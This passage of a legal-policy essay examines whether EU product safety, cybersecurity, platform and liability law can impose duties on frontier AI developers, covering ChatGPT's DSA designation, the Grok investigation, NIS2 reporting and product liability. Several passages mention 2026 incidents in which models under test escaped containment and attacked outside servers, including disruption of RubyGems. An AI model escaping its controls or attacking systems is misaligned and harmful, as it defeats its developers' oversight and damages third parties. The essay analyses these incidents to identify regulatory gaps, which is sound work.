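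Conformity assessment is also difficult to apply to general-purpose models because it usually starts with what a product is for. The manufacturer works out how people will use the product, identifies the hazards, tests for them and compares the results with a standard. A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose. It can write poetry, plan a chemistry experiment and operate a computer, and users keep finding abilities that the developer did not know about. A similar problem arises under the CRA, which assigns products to stricter categories based on their "core functionality", because a general-purpose model may not have one.

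A duty to manage risk can arguably apply to a product with no fixed purpose. The GPSR covers reasonably foreseeable use, whatever the manufacturer intended, and Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to look for systemic risks but not to list every application. An examiner could check whether a developer searched for dangerous capabilities, used good tests, acted on the results and repeated the work after each major update. EU product law already lets some manufacturers rely on an approved quality system, so checking a company's process would not be new.

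I find this reply convincing as a defence of Article 55's duties, but less convincing as a defence of certification. A developer can follow a careful process and still miss a dangerous capability, and a certificate might give the public more confidence than the evidence supports. An outside assessment would be more meaningful if it combined a check of the process with specific tests and pass marks. The tests and pass marks would have to change as models improve, and there is no agreement yet on most of them.

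The EU's planned revision of its common product framework is unlikely to solve this soon. The framework dates from 2008 and contains model clauses on matters such as conformity assessment, which the legislature copies into individual product laws. The Commission announced a revision in 2025, and its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal, the European Product Act, for the third quarter. The plans focus on simpler rules, digital product information and better market surveillance. A revision could still help by setting clearer rules for products that change after sale, but new model clauses alone would not specify which capabilities a frontier developer should test for.

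### Which duties each law can carry

| Example duty | General Product Safety Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | Not normally; perhaps as a temporary condition under Article 28 for consumer products | For some product categories, but only testing of the product's own security |
| Reporting of incidents during testing | No | Only if the incident threatens the security of a product already on the market |
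| Containment and security | Security features that affect consumers' safety | Security of released software and the remote processing it needs |
| Prior authorisation of training | No | No |
| Obedience to an order to halt | Supply of a dangerous consumer product | Supply of an insecure product, and arguably of a secure but dangerous one |

The GPSR's reporting duty covers accidents in which a product on the market kills someone or seriously harms their health. The CRA is slightly more useful for incidents at the developer itself. If an intruder breaks into the system that builds a coding agent and could insert malicious code into users' copies, the developer may have to report the break-in within 24 hours, even if the intruder has not inserted any yet. A test model that escapes and attacks someone else's server would not normally trigger the CRA duty.

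The CRA is of limited use for containment because, according to its preamble, the rules on remote data processing do not require a manufacturer to manage the risks to its network and information systems as a whole. A developer could therefore sell a secure coding agent in full compliance with the CRA while leaving its next model on a poorly protected training cluster.

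## Can platform and network security law carry frontier duties?

The EU also regulates companies through the services they run. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation on online intermediaries, requires the largest platforms and search engines to identify and reduce the harm their services may do to society. The NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law from the same year, requires companies in important sectors to protect their networks and computers as a whole. That could include a company's training cluster, which the Cyber Resilience Act does not require it to secure.

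### What the DSA requires of the largest services

The DSA's strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, and the Commission uses these figures to decide whether to designate a service. Four months after the Commission notifies it of the designation, the provider must:

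- assess the systemic risks that stem from the service's design, functioning or use, at least once a year and again before adding any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks;
- take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them;
- pay for a yearly audit by an independent firm;
- give data to the Commission and to vetted outside researchers.

The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, twice the AI Act's percentage for model providers.

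Companies can dispute the user count. Stripchat, a pornography site, reported about 31 million monthly users after excluding the 49% of visitors who looked at one page and left. The Commission rejected that adjustment and counted about 62 million. According to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026), the EU's General Court held in October 2026 that the Commission, if it gives sufficient reasons, may reject a company's adjustment. The Commission could set a counting method by delegated act but has not done so. Chatbot companies may similarly dispute whether to count users who never cause the chatbot to search the web.

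### Is a chatbot a platform or a search engine?

Under the DSA, an online platform stores information that its users provide and disseminates it to the public at their request. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation fits this definition poorly, because it is private and the model writes half of it. A search engine lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format, which fairly describes ChatGPT when it looks something up online. Recital 119 of the AI Act gives the example of a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer. A chatbot with no web access is probably neither a platform nor a search engine.

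On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, with a deadline of January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. No AI chatbot had received a designation before, Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports. OpenAI's published figures left little room for argument about size:

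| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The latest figure comes from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, and Travel Tomorrow reported the two 2025 figures. ChatGPT search was therefore far above the threshold by October 2025, when, according to GDN Online, a Commission spokesman told journalists that applying the DSA to language models needed a "case-by-case" analysis. The extra duties will start about 15 months later, which is a long time to leave a fast-changing service under the ordinary rules, though still quicker than passing a new law.

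It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) takes it to cover the part that retrieves information but not the part that talks. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the decision does not appear to separate the functions. The Commission did not separate Snapchat's functions either, though it designated the service because of its social network rather than its messaging. The paper also points out that a provider must assess risks from its service's "related systems", and argues that the chat function could be one.

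The Commission has left itself room to take the broader view. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and expects to be able to examine the functions behind it and related systems "where applicable", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Its case for examining the model seems strong, since the same model chats and writes the search answers. The case is weaker for risks unrelated to search. If a user asks ChatGPT for help with a pathogen and the model answers from what it learned in training, OpenAI could say that the risk did not stem from its search engine.

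Another reason to avoid the platform label, according to Stan, is that it would have shielded OpenAI from liability. The DSA does protect companies that host their users' content, at least until they learn that the content is illegal. But this protection covers information that users provide, so it would be hard to argue that it extends to text written by OpenAI's own model.

Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* emphasises that the Commission's test depends on what a service does, not what its provider calls it, so any assistant with live web search and enough European users could be designated next. Designation would also let vetted researchers request data about the assistant's risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could also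 use it to study, for example, how a chatbot responds to suicidal users, but it does not entitle them to test a model before release.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

The DSA and the AI Act both use the term "systemic risk", but a developer that meets its systemic-risk duties under one law may not meet those under the other. The AI Act ties the term to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The DSA lists four kinds of harm without defining the term: the spread of illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to public debate, elections or public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors or people's well-being.

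Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the older law identifies systemic risk better. From definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, they draw four features of a systemic risk:

- the harm affects a large part of a system;
- it damages a group or institution by more than the sum of individual injuries;
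- it may be irreversible;
- it spreads through connections that make it hard to predict.

None of these requires a model to be the most advanced of its kind. A mediocre model that sorts job applications for thousands of employers could discriminate on a large scale, but under the AI Act that risk isn't systemic because it isn't specific to the most capable models. Hacker and colleagues also want regulators to look at combinations, such as several models failing in the same way or a model feeding a social network's algorithms. The DSA suits the second case because it requires a company to assess its service together with the systems connected to it.

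Their criticism is persuasive for harms that grow with the number of people exposed. It is much less persuasive for biological weapons or a large cyberattack, where one capable user could be enough, whether or not the service had 45 million others. The DSA's list also has a weakness. Hacker and colleagues report that critics object that, without a core definition, the meaning of systemic risk is open to political pressure and to negotiation with the platforms.

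Suppose one company adds a modest model, trained with 10^24 operations, to a social network with 60 million European users, while another trains a model with 10^27 operations and sells access only to 300 pharmaceutical firms. The second company is the greater concern if the worry is a new pathogen, but the DSA's risk duties apply to the first. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to the second, and would also apply to the first if the Commission designated its model.

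### A frontier model inside a designated service

When a company builds a frontier model into a service designated under the Digital Services Act, both that act and the AI Act apply. In a study for the European Parliament, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) warn that the company may face two risk assessments at once.

Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to avoid the duplication. Under the recital, a model embedded in a designated platform or search engine is subject to the DSA's risk management framework, and its provider is presumed to fulfil the corresponding duties in the AI Act. The presumption no longer applies if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge and are identified in the model.

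A developer could use this presumption to weaken Article 55. From January 2027, OpenAI could argue that its DSA assessment of ChatGPT search also covers the systemic risks of the model behind it. I doubt that a court would accept this for the most important dangers, because a recital cannot cancel a duty in an article. The presumption also applies only insofar as the model is embedded in the designated service, and OpenAI sells its models directly to businesses too. The DSA's list of systemic risks doesn't mention loss of control over a model. "Public security" might cover a model's help with weapons, but only if the help came through the designated service.

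The Commission should at least be able to avoid contradictory decisions, because it enforces both sets of duties.

### The Grok investigation

The DSA's main test on generative AI so far concerns Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

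On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining two possible failures:

- X may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's well-being.
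- X may not have carried out a special risk assessment and sent the report to the Commission before it deployed those functions.

PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks child safety fears trigger DSA probe* reports that the Commission also extended its investigation into how X recommends posts, opened in December 2023, to include X's switch to recommendations based on Grok.

The duty to assess a feature before deployment is the most interesting part of the case for frontier safety. The AI Act's exclusion for testing does not apply to this duty, so the Commission does not have to decide when a model reaches the market. It only has to show that the new feature was likely to have a critical impact on a designated service's risks. However, the platform makes the assessment itself and can launch the feature without the Commission's approval.

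Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and so belonged in the reports. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI will find it harder to leave ChatGPT's chat function out of its own assessment. But if X can choose which connected systems to assess, the DSA will be of little use against risks from AI models, because a company could leave out the riskiest system.

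The Commission does not appear to have reached a final decision. Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open on 3 December 2026. By then the Commission had fined only three companies under the DSA, despite 20 preliminary findings of infringement, according to *Soziale Medien* on the German newspaper site inSüdthüringen. One of the three was X, but its €120 million fine came before the Grok investigation. The fine concerned transparency, misleading blue checkmarks and researchers' access to data, according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*. X has appealed, and the United States government has asked the court for permission to support it.

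The Commission defends its pace by saying that its decisions have to survive in court. That is reasonable, but a developer may replace its model several times during one investigation. A precise rule can be quicker to enforce. Since December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI tools that digitally undress people without their consent, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of the old one. The ban does help the regulator, which can now point to what the tool produces instead of proving that a company's risk assessment was poor.

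### Does NIS2 cover frontier developers?

NIS2 generally covers companies in listed sectors, such as energy, banking, health and digital infrastructure, that have at least 50 staff or a turnover above €10 million. Training AI models is not on the list, so NIS2 covers a frontier developer only if it also does something that is listed.

OpenAI's clearest link to NIS2 is its search engine. NIS2 covers online search engines and defines them in almost the same words as the DSA does, so after the DSA designation OpenAI could not easily deny that it runs one.

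A developer that sells access to its model through a programming interface may also count as a cloud provider. The directive defines cloud computing as on-demand administration of, and remote access to, a scalable pool of shared computing resources, and its preamble includes software supplied as a service. The developer would reply that its customers receive answers and don't administer any computers. Both readings are plausible. The question matters little for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which already run large cloud businesses.

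Two other NIS2 categories are less promising. The first is data centre services, but the preamble excludes data centres that a company runs for its own purposes, which would rule out many training clusters. The second is research organisations whose primary goal is applied research for commercial use. That might fit a young laboratory with nothing on sale, but probably not a company that earns billions from subscriptions.

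### Security and incident reporting under NIS2

Article 21 of NIS2 requires covered companies to secure the systems they use for their operations as well as those that provide their services. The measures include access controls, encryption, backups, checks on suppliers and plans for handling incidents. A developer covered because of its search engine could therefore have to protect the servers on which it trains its next model. Unlike Article 55 of the AI Act, this duty doesn't depend on whether the model has been released.

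The duty falls on the legal entity that provides the service, which complicates matters for international groups. OpenAI Ireland Limited, for example, publishes the user figures for ChatGPT search. If it is also the regulated entity, its American parent could argue that the directive does not cover a training cluster in the United States.

Enforcement also depends on national law. A single member state normally supervises a search or cloud company, and in OpenAI's case that would probably be Ireland. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the Commission formally warned 19 states, including Ireland, that they had not fully written NIS2 into national law. NIS2 requires states to set maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for "essential" companies, which include large cloud providers, and €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones, such as search engines. Authorities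 can inspect an essential company at any time but generally need evidence of a problem before they investigate an important one.

NIS2 has shorter reporting deadlines than the Code of Practice:

| | NIS2 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious security breach | 24 hours | 5 days |
| Next report | 72 hours after learning of the incident | Updates at least every four weeks |
| Final report | One month after the 72-hour report | 60 days after resolving the incident |
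| Who receives it | National cybersecurity authority or response team | AI Office |

A 2024 implementing regulation under NIS2 for cloud providers, search engines and similar companies classes an incident as significant if it can lead to the theft of the company's trade secrets. The weights of an unreleased frontier model would almost certainly qualify as trade secrets. A company that has not signed the Code can argue that theft alone is not a serious incident under the AI Act, but that argument would fail under NIS2, and the company would have one day to send its first warning.

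NIS2 requires a company to report incidents that significantly affect its own services, so a model's attack on somebody else does not by itself oblige the model's developer to report. When OpenAI's agents disrupted RubyGems, any duty to report would have fallen on RubyGems, if the directive covers it. OpenAI would have had to report only if the episode also compromised its own systems enough to affect its services.

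Graux and colleagues regard incident reporting as one of the main areas where NIS2 overlaps with the AI Act. If a model's weights were stolen, the developer might have to report the theft to both a national authority and the AI Office, on different timetables. Reporting twice is a nuisance, but an early warning to the national authority could also help the AI Office if the two share information.

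### Which duties the two laws can carry

| Example duty | Digital Services Act | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | Only the provider's own assessment before a critical new feature; the outside audit comes later | No |
| Reporting of incidents during testing | No | Thefts and other incidents that significantly affect a covered company |
| Containment and security | Only where it reduces a risk from the designated service | Strong for protection against intruders, weaker for escaping models |
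| Prior authorisation of training | No | No |
| Obedience to an order to halt | Restrictions on a designated service | Orders to correct security failures |

An auditor under the DSA could examine the model behind a search engine, but the auditor's task is to check whether the company met its DSA duties over the past year. The audit can help find a neglected risk, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model.

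The DSA's emergency powers are also narrower than an order to halt. If users face serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures while it investigates a suspected infringement. These might include switching off a feature such as Grok's image editing. In a crisis that seriously threatens public security or public health, the Commission can require designated services to act for up to three months, but each provider chooses its own measures. Neither power would stop a training run or the use of a model inside the company.

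NIS2 leaves a gap in containment. Network controls that keep intruders out can also make it harder for an agent to get out, but the directive does not require a company to test whether its own model can defeat those controls, which was the weakness in the 2026 incidents.

Both laws apply because of the service a company offers, so a company can gain or lose duties without any change in what its model can do. If OpenAI removed web search from ChatGPT and the search engine then stayed below 45 million users for a year, the Commission could end the designation, even though the model would be just as capable of helping with a cyberattack. A developer that trained a more capable model and used it only for its own research might never come under either law.

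## Does product liability create safety duties?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives companies a financial reason to be careful, but it does not require developers to test or secure their models. According to its preamble, it does not even oblige manufacturers to supply security updates, though a manufacturer may have to pay compensation if a missing update leads to an injury. Liability law relies on victims to sue after the harm has happened, whereas the AI Act, product safety law and platform law rely on public authorities to check what companies do.

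### What the directive covers, and where

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a law from 1985 and, like the AI Act, relies on Article 114 TFEU. It imposes liability without fault, which means the victim must show that the product was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless. Its definition of a product expressly includes software. Under the preamble, in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), this covers software used through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The dispute over whether a hosted chatbot is a product under the GPSR therefore matters much less for product liability.

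The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which left products launched that day under neither law. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.) Unless a later update changes them substantially, older models remain under the 1985 rules, which did not clearly cover software.

Each member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and at least four have done so. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve other states had drafts, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed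 only Hungary and Croatia as finished in early November, but seems to have missed the Lithuanian and German acts.

Other states will be late. The Swedish bill would apply only from 1 January 2027, according to the Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland promised to meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December. Delay matters because a victim generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot contradict that law's wording.

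### A consumer injured by a released agent

Suppose that in 2027 a woman with diabetes lets an AI agent on her phone manage her prescriptions. The agent misreads a label and resets her reminders to twice the correct dose of insulin. She follows them and ends up in hospital.

She first has to show that a product injured her, and the developer might reply that she only received bad information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *VI v Krone* (C-65/20, 2021), the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product because it had wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. But the agent did more than give advice, because it read the label and changed the settings. The directive's preamble describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution", which fits this case quite well.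 Someone who only asked a chatbot for the right dose would have a weaker claim.

If an independent company built the agent on a frontier developer's model, the claimant could sue both companies. The model would count as a component, and its developer would be liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The developer could defend itself by proving that the agent's design, or the other company's instructions, caused the defect.

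Next comes damage. Any individual can claim, whether or not they bought the product, for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally.

Her compensation would include medical bills and lost wages, while payment for pain and suffering depends on national law.

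A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public can rightly expect or the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, cybersecurity and any ability to learn after release. A warning alone does not make a dangerous product safe, so a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not protect the developer. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

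A claimant probably cannot prove the defect without the developer's records. If she presents a plausible case, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. Freshfields' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026) expects this could include source code, training data and test reports. A&O Shearman explains that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from suppliers, software providers and other third parties. These could include an outside evaluator, although third parties may refuse to reveal trade secrets. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that Finland's draft is narrower and would not require companies to create new documents.

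The court then presumes that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks certain mandatory safety requirements, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Doubling an insulin dose arguably qualifies as such a malfunction. Once she has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind.

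If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant can instead show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, without explaining how the AI system works. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Even so, a business group has asked the Commission for guidance on them, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

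The developer could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect while the developer controlled the product, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This defence would probably fail here, because AI models are known to misread text. It might succeed for a dangerous capability that no existing test could reveal. The court considers the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what this developer knew, so choosing not to test would not help the developer. Finland does not plan to allow the defence.

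A developer can normally also escape liability if the defect arose after release, but not if software it still controlled caused the defect. Overall, the woman has a good claim unless she carelessly ignored signs that the dose was wrong.

### When a breach of the AI Act counts as a defect

A claimant can rely on the presumption based on safety requirements if the requirement is mandatory, concerns product safety and is meant to protect against the risk of the damage the claimant suffered. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models only partly meet these conditions.

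Article 55 is mandatory, so it meets the first condition. The Code of Practice is voluntary, so breaking it does not trigger the presumption. A court could still treat the Code as evidence of what the public can expect.

It is less clear whether Article 55 contains product safety requirements. Freshfields includes the duties for general-purpose models among the AI Act's "safety obligations", but adds that a breach of purely formal requirements will typically not establish a defect. A developer might also argue that Article 55 regulates the developer's conduct, such as how it evaluates a model, and not the properties of the product. That argument is weaker for the duty to reduce systemic risks, because developers usually reduce those risks by changing the model or its safeguards.

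The woman with diabetes would have trouble meeting the third condition, because Article 55 addresses harm that can spread on a large scale and her injury resulted from one misread label. If thousands of users received the same wrong dose, or if a model helped a terrorist release a pathogen, the victims could more plausibly argue that Article 55 was meant to protect them.

| AI Act duty | Would a breach support the presumption? |
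|---|---|
| Notifying the Commission and keeping documents | Probably not, because these duties are mostly formal |
| Evaluating the model | Uncertain; stronger if a proper test would have revealed the danger |
| Reducing systemic risks | Arguable, if the injury is part of a large-scale harm |
| Reporting serious incidents | Probably not, because reporting does not change the product |
| Protecting the model and its servers | Arguable, if poor security made the released product dangerous |

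The pathogen case would still be difficult. The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability just because a third party's act also contributed to the damage, and the preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a flaw. But the families would first have to show that the model was defective, and a court may not expect a product to be safe when someone uses it to commit murder. The presumption could be decisive here, because the burden would shift to the developer if it had broken a safety rule meant to prevent that danger.

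A claimant does not have to wait for the Commission to fine the developer. A national court could decide for itself whether the developer broke Article 55, and could ask the Court of Justice what the article means. If the Commission has already acted, its findings would help the claimant, but under the preamble, a recall alone does not create a presumption of a defect.

### A company hacked by a model under test

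Suppose an unreleased model breaks out of a test in California and attacks a French software company, much as models under test attacked several organisations in 2026. The company spends €2 million restoring its servers and loses some customers.

A company cannot claim for its losses under the Product Liability Directive, because only individuals have a right to compensation. A self-employed programmer with the same losses could not claim either, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for work and purely financial loss. Theft of data also does not count as its destruction.

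A hobbyist might have a stronger claim. If the attack permanently deleted the family photographs he kept on the company's servers, he would be eligible to claim, and product liability law would cover his type of loss. The developer could then defend itself by proving that it never placed the model on the market or put it into service.

The hobbyist's best answer is that the developer put the model into service by using it. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use, and putting into service means the first commercial use "in the Union" of a product not yet placed on the market. He could cite *Veedfald* (C-203/99, 2001), in which a fluid that a Danish public authority had made for its own hospitals ruined a donated kidney. The Court of Justice rejected the authority's argument that it had never put the fluid into circulation.

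However, the hospital had used the fluid to treat a patient, whereas the developer was still testing its model in California. In the same judgment, the Court accepted that the exemption covers uses the producer did not intend, such as use before manufacture is complete. The hobbyist's claim would be stronger if the developer's European staff already used the model for ordinary work, or if the test involved a model already on sale.

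Under the directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gianmarco Gori, a Brussels legal researcher, asked Soares whether a developer can simply say that it did not want an escape to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one.

The "against their will" argument comes from the preamble, which refers to someone other than the manufacturer causing the product to leave the manufacturing process. This fits a thief who copies an unreleased model's weights, but not a model that gets out by itself, because a model is not a person. The developer may not need the argument, though, since the article itself requires only proof that the developer did not place the model on the market or put it into service. How well the developer contained the model does not matter, so a developer that left its test environment open to the internet would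 have the same defence as one that took every reasonable precaution.

### Fault-based law and the withdrawn directive

Precautions matter much more under national fault-based law, which the directive leaves in place. The French company could argue that the developer's carelessness caused its losses. EU rules generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, so the developer could not avoid French law merely by testing in California.

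The result would vary between countries. French law generally requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, which can include a company's financial losses. German negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial loss, but it allows claims where the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the claimant, which again raises the question of whether Article 55 is such a law. Italy requires anyone carrying out a dangerous activity to prove that they took all suitable precautions. If an Italian court accepted that testing a hacking agent is dangerous, the developer would have to justify its containment measures.

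Elsewhere, the victim usually has to prove fault. The Code's commitments on isolated test environments could help show what a careful developer does, but the victim would still need to know what happened inside the laboratory.

The Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have made some of these claims easier. It covered claims by businesses as well as individuals, and in certain cases it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. But its disclosure rules covered only high-risk AI systems, so they might not have helped the victim of an unreleased general-purpose model.

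The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development, which would address the main gap in the second case. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. This is a reasonable argument against adding more duties, but the AI Act does not help the victim, because it provides for fines, not compensation.

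### Does liability make developers careful?

The main argument for liability is that developers know more about their models than regulators do. A developer that must pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to look for the cheapest effective precautions, including ones that no regulator has thought of. Liability without fault strengthens this incentive, because a developer cannot avoid paying by showing that it followed common practice. Insurers may also demand tests before they cover a model.

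Product liability should encourage independent testing before release and security for products on sale. It does much less for incidents during testing, because a near miss injures nobody, so it leads to no claim. A developer might keep fewer records if it fears having to disclose them in court. Neither the Product Liability Directive nor a claim for damages can require a permit for a training run or give a regulator the power to halt one.

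The incentive also weakens when the possible loss is larger than the company's assets. Suppose a containment system costs €1 billion a year and cuts the annual chance of a €400 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an expected loss of:

0.005 × €400 billion = €2 billion a year

Society should therefore want the developer to buy the system. But if the developer has assets of €40 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected saving is:

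0.005 × €40 billion = €200 million a year

Liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent harm that it could not pay for, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. A developer that cared only about its own money would not spend €1 billion to avoid losing €200 million. The directive forbids national caps on liability, but that does not help once a company is bankrupt. The problem is smaller for Google, whose parent company is very rich, than for a start-up with a comparable model. But no company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions of people, and an even worse disaster might leave nobody to sue.

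Insurance can help only up to the limit insurers will accept, and they have little data for pricing a catastrophe. The directive leaves most nuclear accidents to international conventions, under which a plant's operator is liable without fault and must hold insurance or other financial security. EU law has no equivalent regime for frontier AI.

The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers, preferably without public money. It also makes a foreign manufacturer's EU representative liable, which may include the representative that a frontier developer must appoint under the AI Act. The representative could have far less money than the developer. A&O Shearman reports that the German parliament has asked its government to consider compulsory insurance for representatives and a privately funded compensation fund, but the request is not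 binding. A fund would help victims, but it would make developers more careful only if riskier developers had to pay more into it.

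## How far can the internal market power support a new law?

Permits for training runs, and firm duties for models that never leave the company, would need a new law. Article 114 TFEU is the obvious legal basis, because the AI Act already rests on it and it lets Parliament and the Council amend the Act without every government's consent. But a government that lost the vote could ask the Court of Justice to annul the amendment, arguing that it has too little to do with the internal market.

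### The test

Article 114 covers measures that bring national rules closer together and "have as their object the establishment and functioning of the internal market". The internal market is the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. The Court restated the conditions in *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019). Differences between national laws justify an EU law only if they obstruct trade, or are likely to, and the EU law aims to remove or prevent the obstacles. Distorted competition can also justify an EU law, but only if the distortion is appreciable.

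Suppose France required a private laboratory to test every new frontier model, Germany required a different test at a government institute, and Poland required nothing. A developer would have to pass two tests to sell the same model in all three countries. An EU law that replaced both tests with one would clearly meet the conditions for using the internal market power.

The EU does not have to wait until member states pass conflicting laws. In a 2015 case about seal products (C-398/13 P), the Court of Justice held that a law's preamble need only describe the general situation that led to it, without naming the states whose rules cause the problem. The AI Act's preamble is similarly general, mentioning only that "certain Member States" had explored national rules.

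A law with a real link to trade can be strict. Article 114(3) requires the Commission to base its proposals on a high level of protection for health, safety, the environment and consumers, taking account of new scientific facts. The Court accepts that safety can be a decisive factor in the legislature's choices. Legislators who mainly want to prevent catastrophes can therefore use Article 114, but they must show that their law also addresses obstacles to trade between member states.

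### What the Court has annulled and upheld

The main limit on the internal market power comes from a case about tobacco advertising. In 1998 the EU banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship, and Germany challenged the ban. In *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), the Court accepted that banning tobacco advertisements in magazines could help trade, because national rules were getting stricter and states would probably start to block foreign magazines. But it found that banning advertising on posters, parasols and ashtrays did not help trade in those products. The directive also let states keep stricter rules, so a product that complied with it still had no right to circulate freely.

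The Court also rejected the argument about competition. It accepted that advertising agencies in lenient countries had an advantage, but found the effects on competition too "remote and indirect". It reasoned that if the smallest distortion were enough, the EU's powers would be practically unlimited. The Court annulled the whole directive because it could not remove the unlawful parts without rewriting the text. The EU later passed a narrower ban on advertising in print, on radio and online, and the Court rejected Germany's challenge to it in 2006.

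The Court has accepted that Article 114 can support a complete ban on a product, even though a ban does not help anyone trade in that product. The EU had prohibited the sale of snus, a moist tobacco that users put under the lip, everywhere except Sweden. Swedish Match, a tobacco company, challenged the ban, and the Court upheld it in 2004 (C-210/03). When the EU first acted, two member states had already prohibited such products and a third had passed a ban, so national rules were already dividing the tobacco market.

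The Court went further in *Vodafone* (C-58/08, 2010), which concerned EU limits on the price of mobile calls made abroad. The In-House Lawyer's *ECJ rules on the validity of the Roaming Regulation* describes the extremely high retail charges of the time and national regulators' failed attempts to deal with them. The Court upheld the EU's caps because it concluded that states were under pressure to cap retail prices themselves and would probably do so in different ways.

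The most useful precedent for amending the AI Act is the EU's 2017 amendment to its firearms directive. The original 1991 directive set common rules for buying, owning and transporting civilian firearms. After several terrorist attacks, the EU tightened those rules and banned some semi-automatic weapons. The Czech Republic, supported by Hungary and Poland, argued that the amendment was about fighting crime and had nothing to do with trade.

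The Court rejected this argument in 2019 because it judged the amendment together with the directive it changed. Had it judged the amendment alone, the EU could still have achieved the same result by repealing the old directive and adopting a new one that included the stricter rules. When a law under Article 114 has already removed obstacles to trade, the legislature may adapt it to new circumstances and new knowledge. The Court added that firearms endanger the public as well as their users, so public safety is essential to the rules on owning them. The EU could make a very similar argument about frontier models after the break-ins of 2026.

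### Independent testing before release

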